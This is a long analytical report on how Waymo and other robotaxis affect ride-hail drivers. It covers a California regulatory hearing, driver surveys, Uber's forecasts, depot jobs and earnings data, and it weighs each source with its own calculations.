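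Mason asked how many cars had stopped. Stoddard refused to tell him, saying the number was a trade secret because someone could combine it with a map of the dark traffic signals to work out how heavily Waymo was using its fleet. Reyes replied that companies had used the same reasoning to delay the release of data on ordinary ride-hail trips. Without the number, the drivers could say that stalled cars had endangered people but could not show how widespread the problem was.

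The drivers' case for equal rules was more concrete about children. Reyes said ride-hail drivers can lose their accounts, and so their income, if they carry unaccompanied minors without following the commission's rules. Waymo's terms also prohibited unaccompanied minors in California, but Stoddard acknowledged the company knew of parents who had sent children alone. Augusto cited a New York Times article in which parents said they used Waymo because Uber and Lyft drivers cancel when they learn the passenger is a minor.

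Augusto said that a company that cannot follow existing rules should not be on the road. This was the closest the drivers came to an argument about income, because a competitor that ignores a rule drivers obey gets the fare, though Augusto did not make that connection himself. The union pursued the point on 17 March with a formal complaint asking the commission to investigate and suspend Waymo's licence, according to SEIU 1021's *California Gig Workers Union files complaint against Waymo*.

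Uber's lawyer, Vid Prabhakaran, also spoke. He said that no autonomous vehicles were operating on Uber's platform in California, so the power cut could not have affected any. He repeatedly asked for flexible rules, partly because a ride-hail platform, a fleet owner and an outside operator might share responsibility for safety. Uber has this kind of arrangement with Lucid and Nuro, but nobody mentioned it. Uber and its drivers also disagreed about who should restore suspended permits. Prabhakaran supported letting the commission's staff do it, while Reyes wanted the commissioners themselves to decide after a safety incident.

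Uber's Gravity needs permission from the same commission as Waymo, so any general rule the drivers won against Waymo would probably apply to the Gravity too. This gave the drivers a stake in the proceeding whether or not they knew about Uber's car.

### Why drivers argued about safety

The same union, SEIU 1021, talked more openly about livelihoods in another January statement, *California Gig Workers Union applauds California Public Utilities Commission’s call*. In it, driver Hector Castellanos said that "we can't forget the people who depend on driving to survive". He called it unfair, especially to people who drive for a living, that Waymo's cars shared the streets under different rules. Ashby Resendiz, a driver from San Diego, said drivers wanted a real say in how robotaxis would affect their futures. Despite the statement's headline, the union was welcoming a hearing that San Francisco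 supervisor Bilal Mahmood had proposed at the city's Board of Supervisors.

When the union rallied before a city hearing on 2 March, its conditions for letting Waymo back on the road included "job protections", according to SEIU 1021's *Uber and Lyft drivers join freight, delivery, and San Francisco city and county workers*. Jobs were therefore probably part of the motive in January too, though this doesn't make the safety complaints insincere. Augusto works on the streets where the cars stalled, and a stalled car in front of him both delays him and puts him at risk.

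The choice of argument made sense for a group of contractors. An employee replaced by a machine can point to a dismissal and may be owed notice or severance pay. A ride-hail driver gets fewer offers, which could equally be due to a slow month or too many other drivers. Uber never promised the driver a number of trips, and Waymo has no contract with the driver. KQED reported that California had recently given Uber and Lyft drivers collective bargaining rights, but these do not oblige Waymo to negotiate with them. The drivers needed a regulator or a legislature to influence Waymo, and this regulator had asked about safety.

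The San Francisco power cut was also widely known, and there was video of the stalled cars, whereas lost income is much harder to prove. Seven months later, drivers in Atlanta campaigned openly about falling earnings, but their union had no aggregated figures, only anecdotes and screenshots members had shared on WhatsApp, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026).

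Safety concerns also brought the drivers allies. Firefighters and Teamsters freight and delivery workers joined the March rally. Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance supported much of the drivers' case at the commission and warned that an earthquake could strand far more cars than remote staff could handle. His support is striking because taxi drivers had long made the same complaint about Uber, that it competed with them under easier rules. He also objected to the word "robotaxi", telling the commission that these vehicles "are not taxis any more than TNCs are taxis". TNC is California's term for companies such as Uber and Lyft.

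The disadvantage of a safety argument is that Waymo can answer it by improving its cars. If the cars handle the next power cut well, the case for removing them weakens, but drivers lose just as many trips. Waymo also had good crash statistics, which became harder to dismiss when the insurers' institute published its analysis in July.

Equal treatment is also hard to define. Suspending Waymo's permit would have removed more than 800 cars from San Francisco, going by the fleet size Lucci gave that month, while suspending a careless driver removes only one. Drivers could defend the larger penalty on the grounds that a software fault can affect the whole fleet at once, as it did on 20 December. They would then be arguing for special rules for robotaxis, though they had asked for robotaxis to follow the same rules as everyone else.

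In any case, the commission did not take the cars away. Waymo set its California record for monthly rides in September 2026.

### Drivers who were not worried

Two dozen people are a tiny share of California's ride-hail drivers, and many others had been calm about robotaxis for years. In Fortune (2016), Robert Berger, a 65-year-old retiree in Florida who drove for extra cash, said he would be scared if he drove full-time, but "I don't think it's going to happen quickly". When Uber first tried self-driving cars in San Francisco later that year, KQED found three drivers who did not seem very worried about becoming obsolete. One of them, part-time driver Jason Bow, accepted whatever would come.

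Other drivers thought the job involved too much besides driving. Julian Jackson, who drove in Columbus, Ohio, told Fortune (2017) that passengers treat a car with more respect when someone is watching, and that a driver can tell them not to eat in it. Quartz's *What keeps Uber drivers from worrying about self-driving cars*, written by a driver who had discussed the subject with thousands of others, described the work as a mix of driving, navigation, customer service and running a business.

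The most detailed study of these attitudes is by Schuster, Van Fossen and colleagues (2024), in *Disadvantaged workers are not all alike in attitudes towards automation*. Between March and July 2021, they held 17 online focus groups with 53 American drivers who carried passengers, delivered food and parcels, or did both. Before the discussions, they asked the drivers whether self-driving vehicles would change the size of their company's workforce.

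| Expected effect on the workforce | In 2 years | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase | 20% | 11% | 5% |
| No change | 69% | 40% | 13% |
| Decrease | 11% | 49% | 82% |

Only 45 of the 53 drivers answered these questions. The drivers' long-term forecast was similar to the general public's. In a survey of 4,631 American adults that UC San Diego researchers analysed, about 85% said widespread use of driverless cars would cost ride-hail and delivery drivers jobs. That survey also dates from 2021, according to HealthDay (2026). But only ten of the 53 drivers in the focus groups said they worried that the cars would eventually replace them. Most expected the occupation to shrink but did not expect to still be in it by then.

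Schuster and colleagues started from a common theory that workers in the weakest position in the labour market fear automation most. They argue that these drivers were an exception because they had so little security to lose. Most saw the work as temporary and already dealt with unpredictable earnings. *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), an interview study, fits this explanation. The truck drivers interviewed worried more about their livelihoods, while the Uber and Lyft drivers talked more about the effects on passengers and other road users. One called Uber "a great college job, but not a good career". Another said he couldn't wait for fully autonomous cars, though a third thought they were unfair to people who depend on driving for income.

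If the explanation is right, concern should be greatest among people who have driven for years and have no other income. Berger, the part-time driver in Florida, made the same distinction in 2016. The drivers in the focus groups had done the work for less than three years on average, compared with Augusto's ten. One worried participant had been unemployed for medical reasons from 2006 until starting to deliver for DoorDash, and expected to be unemployed again without that work. A small protest by full-time drivers is therefore consistent with most drivers being unworried, but its size is a poor measure of how much the worried minority stands to lose.

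Some of the drivers' calm depended on a doubtful argument. One focus group participant thought companies could not do away with drivers because "someone's going to have to be there to clean it up" when a passenger makes a mess, and because passengers left alone might steal from the car or scratch it. Robotaxis do need cleaning, but one worker at a depot can clean many cars in a shift. Ride-hail drivers now do the routine cleaning themselves without separate pay. Robotaxis would make this a paid job, but for far fewer people, and not necessarily for former drivers. Several participants also described what they would do while a self-driving car drove, as if the company would still pay them to sit in it.

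The study is small, and its participants volunteered during the pandemic, before most of them could have lost a trip to a robotaxi. A 2025 poll was larger but less rigorous. A drivers' site asked its YouTube audience about the spread of self-driving cars and received more than 1,000 votes, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*. A third of respondents were worried about their livelihoods, while others expected regulation, cost and riders' distrust to slow the cars down. Anyone watching the channel could vote, so the result doesn't establish whether worry had grown since 2021.

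The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* treated Uber's unveiling as minor news. It put the story last of the five in its introduction and did not discuss what the car would mean for drivers' jobs. The lead story was the investment bank Jefferies' advice to buy Uber's shares because robotaxis would have "nearly zero impact on growth through 2027". Jefferies calculated that even a million Waymo rides a week would be 1.2% of the American ride-hail market.

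That may reassure shareholders more than drivers, because Waymo's rides were concentrated in a handful of cities, where its share was much higher than 1.2%. Uber's business can grow while its drivers in those cities lose work. The following week, The Rideshare Guy led with the protest against Waymo. After the data company Gridwise published new figures on drivers' earnings that month, the site told drivers that robotaxis were not "a distant threat".

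Sergio Avedian, who writes for the site and has driven for more than a decade, says his fellow drivers are split in an undated column, *What Drivers Really Think About AVs*. Some point to bad weather and roadworks and conclude that the technology isn't ready. Others follow every expansion announcement and estimate how many years of work they have left. Avedian says most are not panicking, and he doesn't expect robotaxis to replace drivers suddenly. He thinks they will take the short, predictable trips in well-mapped areas first, leaving human drivers with nightlife and irregular demand. He advises drivers to know what each mile costs them so they can tell which of the remaining trips are worth taking.

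## How long Uber says drivers have, and what work it offers instead

Avedian recommends that drivers work out what each mile costs, which helps them choose between today's trips. A driver considering another five-year car loan also needs an estimate of how long ride-hail work will last. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has given one, and the company has suggested other work for drivers. His dates are plausible for Uber as a whole but a poor guide for drivers in San Francisco or Los Angeles, and the other work is probably too scarce to support many people who now drive full-time.

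### Khosrowshahi's dates

In February 2026, Khosrowshahi forecast that robots would make most of Uber's trips, but he was less definite about the timing than summaries suggest. He said that in 15 to 20 years "you're going to start getting there", according to *Uber CEO predicts most rides could be robot operated within 20 years* (Angelo, 2026). If he meant that literally, robots might not make most of the trips until well after 2046.

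An Uber spokesperson pointed Angelo to Khosrowshahi's past remarks that the number of drivers and couriers on the app would keep growing for several years. Khosrowshahi said that after five years or more the future of work becomes "more of an issue for society at large". He was talking about AI in general, which he expects to be able to do the work of 70% to 80% of people within ten years. On that timetable, AI could do most other jobs before robots make most of Uber's trips. That is limited reassurance for drivers, because one who loses work in the 2040s would be looking for a new job after many other jobs had already been automated.

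In September 2025, Khosrowshahi talked about robotaxis displacing drivers in 10 to 15 years. Five months later, he said it would be 15 to 20 years before robots made most of the trips. The two estimates may be consistent, since robotaxis could displace many drivers before they make most of the trips. But a 45-year-old driver would plan differently if the work were likely to disappear in 2036 rather than 2046.

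In August 2026, Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, predicted that in 15 or 20 years nobody will own a car or hold a driving licence (Fore, 2026, *The end of the driver's license*). Macdonald was making a point about car ownership, but if nobody has a licence, nobody drives for Uber either, which goes further than anything Khosrowshahi said. The prediction also helps explain the 20 million robotaxis Khosrowshahi eventually expects. At 25 trips a day each, they would make 3.5 billion trips a week, more than ten times what Uber handles now. Ride-hail could only get that big if people gave up their own cars in large numbers.

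Khosrowshahi was more cautious with investors that month. On Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), he said lawmakers' concerns about job losses were "real", along with their concerns about safety and congestion. The examples he then gave were school buses, emergency vehicles, power failures and motorcades in Washington. He thought robotaxis would spread more slowly than AI software had, partly because of regulation, and said that "sometimes you got to slow down" to get rules that last. (Uber was by then asking lawmakers to keep a place for human drivers.)

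He has business reasons to predict that drivers' jobs are safe for years but that robotaxis will eventually take over. Uber needs people to keep signing up to drive, and it also wants investors and robotaxi developers to see it as the place where robotaxis will find passengers. In *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*, Singh counts more than 30 autonomous-vehicle partners. The forecast could still be right, and parts of it can be checked.

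### Could the number of drivers keep growing?

Worldwide, it probably can. Khosrowshahi told investors in August that robotaxis were making "hundreds of thousands" of trips a week, compared with about 300 million trips on Uber, or less than 0.5%. He did not make clear whether he was counting only robotaxis on Uber's app. Uber completed 4.1 billion trips in the third quarter, 16% more than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. That is about 312 million trips a week, roughly 43 million more than a year before.

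Uber says the daily trip count for its partners' robotaxis is often between the mid-20s and the low 30s. At 28 trips a day, about 220,000 robotaxis would be needed to absorb one year's growth of 43 million weekly trips. In August Uber had commitments for about 120,000 vehicles over the next few years. It announced just over 2,000 by 2027, according to a November headline on the French financial site ABC Bourse, *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). Two thousand cars would make about 0.1% of Uber's current trips, and all 120,000 would make 7% or 8%.

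The schedule can also slip. In August, Khosrowshahi said Uber had robotaxis in seven cities and was on track for 15 by the end of the year. He listed the Lucid and Nuro launch in the Bay Area among those to come, but it has since moved to 2027. According to PYMNTS's *Uber Looks to AI and Autonomous Vehicles to Drive Next-Gen Growth*, he also expected robotaxis to lose money "for a few years", which gives Uber some reason not to hurry.

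So the average Uber worker can reasonably expect to have years of work left. But Uber's trips include food deliveries and motorbike rides in Brazil, and the workforce it expects to grow includes couriers. The total workforce could rise every year until 2030 while the number of people driving passengers in American cities fell. And if the number of drivers grows faster than the number of trips left for them, drivers will spend less of their working time on trips and earn less per hour.

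### Three forecasts

Jefferies made its forecast in January 2026, when Uber's shares had dropped 17% since late September on fears about robotaxis. Its figure of 1.2% of American ride-hail trips assumed that Waymo would reach its target of a million rides a week by the end of the year. The size of the whole market follows:

1,000,000 ÷ 0.012 ≈ 83 million rides a week

That is about 4.3 billion a year. The Rideshare Guy reported that Jefferies expected an even smaller effect on Uber's bookings growth, 0.07% to 0.11% in 2026 and 2027. That is presumably because Uber's bookings also include deliveries and foreign trips, and because some of Waymo's riders would otherwise have taken a Lyft or driven themselves.

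A rough estimate based on California suggests that Waymo had not reached a million rides a week. Hubbard found about 51,000 rides a day there in September. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), the German version of Herger's breakdown, lists more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, which works out at about 24 rides per car per day. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put the national fleet at 4,000 in October. If all of those cars were as busy as the Californian ones, Waymo was providing about 680,000 rides a week, or 0.8% of Jefferies' market.

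The true number could be lower, because the fleet counts are minimums and cars in newer cities may have fewer riders. It could also be higher, since the four million trips a month in Herger's title would be about 1.1% of the market, but each car would have to make 33 trips a day, which seems high. In either case, Jefferies did not underestimate Waymo's performance in 2026.

Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro. At 24 rides a day each, they would provide 3.4 million rides a week, or 4% of the market. That would make Jefferies's prediction of "nearly zero impact" through 2027 harder to defend, at least for the last few months. But Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, gives an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, and the fleet was at roughly 4,000 in late November, so I would not treat the 2027 target as a forecast.

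In 2025, Goldman Sachs predicted that the number of robotaxis in the United States would grow from 1,500 that year to about 35,000 in 2030, when they would have about 8% of the ride-hail market. That is growth of nearly 90% a year. The table compares the number of robotaxis if growth were steady at that rate with Waymo's fleet alone.

| Year | Goldman's path, all American robotaxis | Waymo's fleet |
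|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,500 | about 2,000 (October) |
| 2026 | 2,800 | about 4,000 (October) |
| 2027 | 5,300 | 20,000 (target for the end of the year) |
| 2028 | 9,900 | |
| 2029 | 18,600 | |
| 2030 | 35,000 | |

Waymo alone is already ahead of Goldman's forecast. If it hits its 2027 target of 20,000 cars, it will be two years ahead. Even if it gets only a third of the way there from 4,000, it will have more than 9,000, nearly Goldman's number for 2028. The market share Goldman predicts for robotaxis roughly fits Jefferies' figures, since 35,000 cars at 24 rides a day would provide about 7% of 83 million weekly rides. So the date is probably the weakest part of Goldman's forecast, and robotaxis could well reach 8% before 2030.

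S&P Global, a financial data company, expects robotaxis to overtake human-driven rides in about 2041, at the near end of Khosrowshahi's range. If Goldman is right that robotaxis will have 8% of the market in 2030, their share would have to grow by about 18% a year to reach 50% by 2041. The fleet would have grown by nearly 90% a year over the previous five years. Some slowdown is likely, because companies start with the easiest cities and every extra car costs money. But if the share grew by 40% a year, robotaxis would pass 50% in late 2035 or 2036. Nobody in 2026 has good evidence about growth rates in the 2030s, so I think drivers should take the 2041 forecast to mean that robotaxis could pass 50% at any time from the mid-2030s on, or might never do so.

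### A tenth of one region

All these percentages are national, but robotaxis operate only in certain areas. If Waymo's California rides divide between its two large fleets in proportion to the number of cars, the Bay Area has about 200,000 rides a week, which is 0.24% of Jefferies' 83 million.

The Bay Area has a little over 2% of the country's population, so if people there used ride-hail at the average American rate, they would take about 1.9 million rides a week. Waymo's share of those rides would be around a tenth, more than forty times the share that the same Waymo rides make up nationally. This estimate is crude. People in dense places use ride-hail more than average, which would make Waymo's share smaller. Uber says that over half of eligible consumers in its dense American markets used the app in the past year, compared with under 10% in sparse ones. But Waymo doesn't cover the whole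 Bay Area, and its share is larger for drivers who work mainly in the parts it covers.

The earlier utilisation arithmetic matters more to that driver than anything Goldman or Jefferies published. If robotaxis take a tenth of the trips while total demand stays the same and no drivers leave, drivers lose a tenth of their paid work on average.

Demand can grow, though. Uber's finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, told investors in August that trips in Los Angeles and San Francisco had grown meaningfully faster than in the rest of the country. He linked this to insurance savings that Uber was putting back into the Californian market. The growth is evidence against the assumption that every Waymo ride takes income from a driver. It doesn't show what drivers earned, because the number of drivers could have grown too.

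Uber's growth elsewhere helps them less. Khosrowshahi said its rides and deliveries were growing significantly faster in sparse markets than in dense ones. Robotaxis will probably reach sparse markets last, so growth there could keep Uber's national driver numbers rising for a long time. But a driver with a family and a lease in Oakland can't easily move to a small town in Ohio for the work.

### Delivery and paid AI tasks

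Uber's first suggestion for drivers with fewer passengers is to switch to delivery, which is the easiest change because they already have a car and the app. Khosrowshahi said in a February interview that he didn't believe AI could replace delivery and shopping work anytime soon.

By August he was more excited about machines that deliver. He told investors that Uber was working with makers of pavement robots, including Serve and Cartken. He was also "increasingly optimistic" about drones, which he said could cut a 30-minute delivery to 10 or 15 minutes, though it would take time to make them affordable. The two statements are compatible, because a drone can't yet do somebody's weekly shop, but together they suggest that delivery would only be temporary work for drivers.

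A more immediate problem is that delivery already has couriers. If displaced drivers join them and orders don't grow as fast, everyone waits longer between jobs. Khosrowshahi described the reverse in Brazil, where new competition in food delivery had drawn in motorbike riders who also carry passengers and had raised the cost of securing them. So people do switch between the two kinds of work, and their bargaining position depends on how many others are available. In an American city where robotaxis were taking passengers, switching would add workers to delivery and probably lower pay.

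Demand for meal delivery also peaks at certain times. If human drivers on a hybrid network mostly cover busy evenings, dinner deliveries will compete with rides for the same hours, and neither will provide much work on quiet weekday afternoons.

In October 2025 Uber launched a programme that lets its contractors do small paid AI-training tasks on their phones when they are not driving, such as evaluating an AI system's answers, translating, and reviewing content. The following month, Uber described "multiple gigs" as one of its strategic priorities and said they would broaden earning opportunities for 9.4 million drivers and couriers.

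These tasks make sense as a supplement to driving, since even badly paid ones would earn drivers something during an unpaid hour outside an airport. To replace driving, there would have to be an enormous amount of this work. If 100,000 people, about 1% of Uber's workforce, did 35 hours a week at a hypothetical $15 an hour, their pay would come to $2.7 billion a year. We can't tell how close Uber is to that without knowing what the tasks pay and how many there are, and drivers have reason to want both figures before they count on the income.

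Drivers would also compete with people in countries with much lower wages, who can often do the same phone tasks unless the work needs local knowledge or a particular language. AI is also getting better at evaluating and translating text. If Khosrowshahi is right that AI will be able to do most people's work within ten years, these tasks may well disappear before the driving does.

Office jobs at Uber are not an obvious alternative for drivers either. *Uber is cutting 3,300 jobs despite double-digit growth* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the company announced in September 2026 that it was cutting 3,300 employees, a group that does not include drivers. Khosrowshahi said the change would make Uber "faster and smarter" as it invested billions in autonomous vehicles. Krishnamurthy had already said AI should reduce costs in customer support, which is one of the kinds of work that driverless cars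 create.

### Cleaning and servicing the cars

Robotaxi companies can make a better case about depot jobs. Burleigh (2026) reports that Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, insists the technology isn't taking human work and says the company will still need technicians and operators. Leah Kaplan, a researcher at George Washington University, makes the point more carefully in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025). She says that removing the driver splits the job into remote operation, customer support, maintenance and dealing with incidents. That leaves open how many people these jobs will need.

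The best-documented example is in Nashville, where Flexdrive, a Lyft subsidiary, cleans, charges, inspects and repairs cars owned by Waymo. In August 2026 Business Insider interviewed former Lyft drivers who now work at the depot. Landymore (2026) retold their accounts for the technology site Futurism in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*, a title more scornful than the workers were.

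Chauncy Thompson inspects, charges and cleans the cars and checks their tyre pressure. He strongly prefers this to driving for Lyft, partly because the hours are consistent. Jonathan Baines, who drove for Lyft for more than a decade, misses talking to passengers but says of the work itself, "I love this more." He also hopes it will lead to other jobs in the industry.

Lyft arranged these interviews, as Landymore points out, so we should expect to hear from satisfied people. Baines also had relevant management experience before he moved from driving to the depot, so his route is not open to most drivers. According to Lyft's profile of him, he had run operations at the department store Nordstrom, and he applied to lead fleet operations at the depot.

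Reist (2026) gives a harsher account from San Francisco in *Cleaning Up Poop*, an interview with an anonymous contract worker at Waymo's depots. It was written for Bay Area Current, a local left-wing site that calls the cars "job stealers on wheels". The worker had found human excrement and worse on the back seats, and Reist accuses Waymo of poor labour practices. Like Lyft's interviewees, the worker was not randomly chosen, but cleaning up after strangers is clearly part of the job at any depot.

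Lyft was due to open a larger, 80,000-square-foot depot in Nashville in October, with more than 70 full-time jobs for technicians, operations leads and service coordinators, according to The Next Web's *Waymo robotaxis go live on the Lyft app in Nashville*. Landymore says half of the depot's workforce will be former ride-hail drivers. Lyft says only that current or former Lyft drivers had taken 50% of the full-time roles filled so far, which is a good record but doesn't commit it to the same share of the remaining jobs.

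Axios' *Why Lyft could be Waymo's ideal ride-hailing partner* (2026) says those 70 people will look after "hundreds" of cars, while Herger's list has just over 100 in Nashville at the start of September. The table shows three possibilities, assuming 24 rides per car per day, as in California, and 80 trips a week for a full-time human driver (two an hour for 40 hours).

| Cars at the depot | Depot jobs per car | Full-time drivers needed for the same rides | Drivers per depot job |
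|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 210 | 3 |
| 300 | 0.23 | 630 | 9 |
| 500 | 0.14 | 1,050 | 15 |

Nashville's cars may be less busy than California's, and some of their riders would not have booked a human driver. The 70 jobs also exclude the existing depot and remote workers. Even so, I find it hard to get the ratio near one to one. Using the middle row, if half the jobs go to former drivers, one former driver would be hired for every 18 drivers' worth of rides. With the same staffing, the 35,000 robotaxis in Goldman's forecast would support about 8,000 depot jobs and provide as many rides as roughly 73,000 full-time drivers.

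Remote work doesn't provide enough jobs to close the gap. According to Hubbard, Waymo's remote team helped its Californian cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. That is about 1,760 times a day. If each instance took five minutes, which is a guess, the work would fill about 18 eight-hour shifts a day. Even five times that, to cover busy periods, would take fewer than 100 people, and they need not live in California.

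A related objection in Nashville Scene, a local weekly, is that driving has long been a way into work for immigrants and people without advanced training, while the replacement jobs are fewer and more technical. Harry Campbell, who covers the industry in The Driverless Digest, told the paper that "the core purpose of automation inevitably means fewer jobs". I think the paper is right that there will be fewer jobs, but only partly right that they are more technical. A technician who calibrates sensors needs training, but Thompson's duties are close to what a conscientious driver already does before a shift. Flexdrive asks for people who are "detail-oriented and technically capable" in its advertisement for a *Fleet Operations Associate (Day Shift)*.

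Depot jobs are often with a contractor rather than Uber or Waymo. Avomo runs the fleets in Austin and Atlanta, where riders book Waymo's cars on Uber, according to the trade newsletter AV Fleet Tech. One issue of the newsletter advertised 15 open technician jobs across the industry. Drivers who lose trips to Waymo therefore have no claim on these jobs and have to apply like anyone else. For this reason, some American drivers' groups want robotaxi companies to pay into transition funds.

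Depot work offers regular hours to those who get it, and they don't have to supply a car. Neither Thompson's nor Baines's account establishes whether it pays more than driving. Depot workers also can't choose when to work, which many drivers say is what they like most about driving. A depot that has cars ready around the clock needs people on fixed shifts, and someone who drives ten hours a week around childcare or another job can't swap those hours for night shifts.

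## What robotaxis have done to drivers' trips and pay

The best evidence on whether driving already pays less where robotaxis operate comes from Gridwise, an American company whose app drivers use to track trips and earnings. Its studies of robotaxi cities seem to contradict each other. They found that hourly pay fell in several cities in 2025, but that by mid-2026 San Francisco's drivers were earning more per quarter than two years before. Most of the robotaxis in these cities were Waymo's, and the robotaxi Uber showed at CES was not yet in service.

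### Trips per hour and pay per trip

Gridwise found that trips per hour fell 5.32% in robotaxi cities in 2025. At the same pay per trip, a driver who had been completing two $12 trips an hour would gross $22.72 an hour instead of $24.00, a loss of about $51 over a 40-hour week. Pay per trip would have to rise 5.6%, to $12.67, to make up the difference.

Robotaxis probably did not cause all of that loss. Trips per hour also fell 2.56% nationwide, which would have cost the same driver 61 cents an hour. Only the other 66 cents is specific to the robotaxi cities, and some of it may have other causes.

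Robotaxis can reduce drivers' hourly earnings by taking trips, so that drivers complete fewer per hour, and by pushing down fares, which lowers the pay for each trip. But if drivers start to leave, riders wait longer and may switch to Waymo, so Uber and Lyft may have to pay more per trip to keep enough drivers on the road.

These effects are hard to distinguish using the platform fee alone. Suppose the rider pays $16 for the trip and Uber pays the driver $12, a fee rate of 25%. If Uber cuts the price to $15 to compete with Waymo and still pays the driver $12, its fee rate drops to 20%. If it keeps the price at $16 and raises the driver's pay to $12.67, the rate drops to about 21%. The fee rates are nearly the same, but the driver earns more per trip only in the second case.

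### What models of mixed fleets predict

Francisco Castro of UCLA, Jian Gao of Amazon and Sébastien Martin of Northwestern University simulated a platform that runs robotaxis alongside human drivers, as Uber plans to. UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber’s Conundrum* summarises their working paper. They based the simulation on 1.1 million ride-hail trips taken in New York City between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. on workdays in January 2020. The simulator sends the nearest car to each request, and riders give up after 20 minutes. Human drivers leave when they earn too little. The platform has already paid for its robotaxis, which stay however little they earn, so it gains by giving them the good trips.

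Drivers then earn less, and some quit, possibly faster than the platform can add robotaxis. When too many riders can't get a car, the platform goes back to favouring human drivers until it owns enough robotaxis to manage without them. The share of people who requested a ride and got one was 93% with 13,000 drivers and no robotaxis, and 84% with 9,000 robotaxis and no drivers. Service fell by about 5% in Times Square and by 13% in Stapleton, a neighbourhood on Staten Island.

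If the simulation is right, drivers' pay could fall, recover for a while and then disappear, so one good year would not mean their work was safe. But Castro and his co-authors modelled only the middle of the working day. Uber says it will need human drivers most at busy hours and weekends, so the simulation may understate how long a platform would keep them. The simulation also fits Austin and Atlanta, where Uber dispatches Waymo's cars, better than California, where Uber does not assign their trips.

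According to another study mentioned in UCLA Anderson Review, adding robotaxis need not hurt drivers and might even help them if the platform uses the right policy for assigning trips. *Beyond Automation* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model by Castro and Frazelle in which paying drivers more can leave them with fewer rides, because the platform buys more robotaxis instead.

Daehoon Noh, Tunay Tunca and Yi Xu of the University of Maryland studied the kind of competition seen in California, between a platform and a company that owns its robotaxis. In Maryland Smith's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026), Tunca explains that the robotaxi company may enter with low prices, which Uber and Lyft have to match. Cheaper rides attract people who would have travelled some other way, and everyone waits longer for a car. The platform has an advantage because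 it can change its supply quickly. It can attract more drivers by taking a smaller commission, whereas a robotaxi company has to buy more cars. Tunca and Xu conclude that the platform usually does better unless robotaxis have a very large cost advantage.

The article does not discuss drivers' incomes. In the situation it describes, each fare would be lower but drivers would have plenty of passengers. In 2025 roughly the opposite happened. Obi, a company that compares ride prices, simulated more than 94,000 ride requests in the San Francisco Bay Area between 27 November 2025 and 1 January 2026, according to Traders Union's *Robotaxi vs Uber*. It compared them with its figures for April 2025:

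| | April 2025 | Late November 2025 to 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 |

Waymo rides went from costing 31% more than Uber rides to costing 13% more, mainly because Uber's prices rose. The later period includes Christmas, when fares may be higher anyway. Still, there is no sign here of a price war that would have cut drivers' pay.

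### Lower hourly pay in 2025

Gridwise's first study of robotaxi cities compared July 2025 with July 2024. According to The Rideshare Guy, hourly pay fell in all four cities studied but rose slightly nationwide. The study also measured utilisation. Hourly pay is utilisation multiplied by pay per hour on trips, so the last column estimates the change in pay per hour on trips from the published changes in the other two.

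| | Hourly pay | Utilisation | Pay per hour on trips (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −3.1% | −3.9% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −8.6% | +4.3% |
| Austin | −5.3% | +1.3% | −6.5% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | +1.4% | −5.1% |
| Nationwide | +1.0% | −2.9% | +4.0% |

Only Los Angeles fits the explanation that robotaxis take trips and leave drivers waiting. Drivers there spent much less of their time with passengers, while their pay for time on trips kept up with the national trend. In Austin and Phoenix, drivers were slightly busier than a year before, so they earned less per hour because their pay for time on trips fell, not because they waited more.

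Cuts in incentives, the extra payments platforms offer drivers, explain part of the drop in pay. Incentives per trip fell 47.1% nationwide and more than 64% in Los Angeles and Phoenix. The Rideshare Guy says companies can make such cuts when they have plenty of drivers. But Austin's pay per hour on trips fell the most, even though its incentives fell by only about a third.

Drivers blamed Waymo most directly in Austin. Veteran drivers there told The Rideshare Guy that their income had dropped steeply, some by 30% to 40% in a year, and almost all of them said the drop began when Waymo arrived. Yet Waymo had only about 100 cars in the city. At the Californian rate of 24 rides per car per day, they would provide about 17,000 rides a week. That is roughly 3% of ride-hail trips in the Austin area, if people there use ride-hail at the average American rate.

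The drivers may well be right about their own earnings, especially if they worked in the areas Waymo covered. But 100 cars cannot have taken a third of the city's trips. Competition from other drivers, lower pay offers or a weaker local market must have caused much of their losses.

### Longer trips or longer waits?

Gridwise (2026) published a second study on 27 January, three weeks after CES. It added Atlanta, covered 2024 and 2025, and left tips out of its pay figures. The 5.32% fall in trips per hour comes from this study. Trips per hour fell faster than the national rate in four of the five cities, and by nearly 10% in Los Angeles.

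Hourly pay again fell in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix, but by less than in the July comparison. The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare* gives the declines as 3.7%, 1.7% and 0.4%, against a national increase of 1.8%. Phoenix's decline could easily be noise. In Los Angeles, trips per hour fell nearly 10% while hourly pay fell only 3.7%, so the average trip paid about 7% more.

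According to Quartz's account of the study, drivers in the robotaxi cities spent more of their shifts waiting in the last quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2024. On average, utilisation fell 2.5% in those cities, only slightly more than the 2.1% fall nationwide.

If drivers in robotaxi cities completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour but spent only 2.5% less of their time on them, the average trip must have taken about 3% longer. Nationwide, trips took only about half a percent longer. So most of the extra drop in trips per hour in robotaxi cities came from longer trips, and very little came from longer waits.

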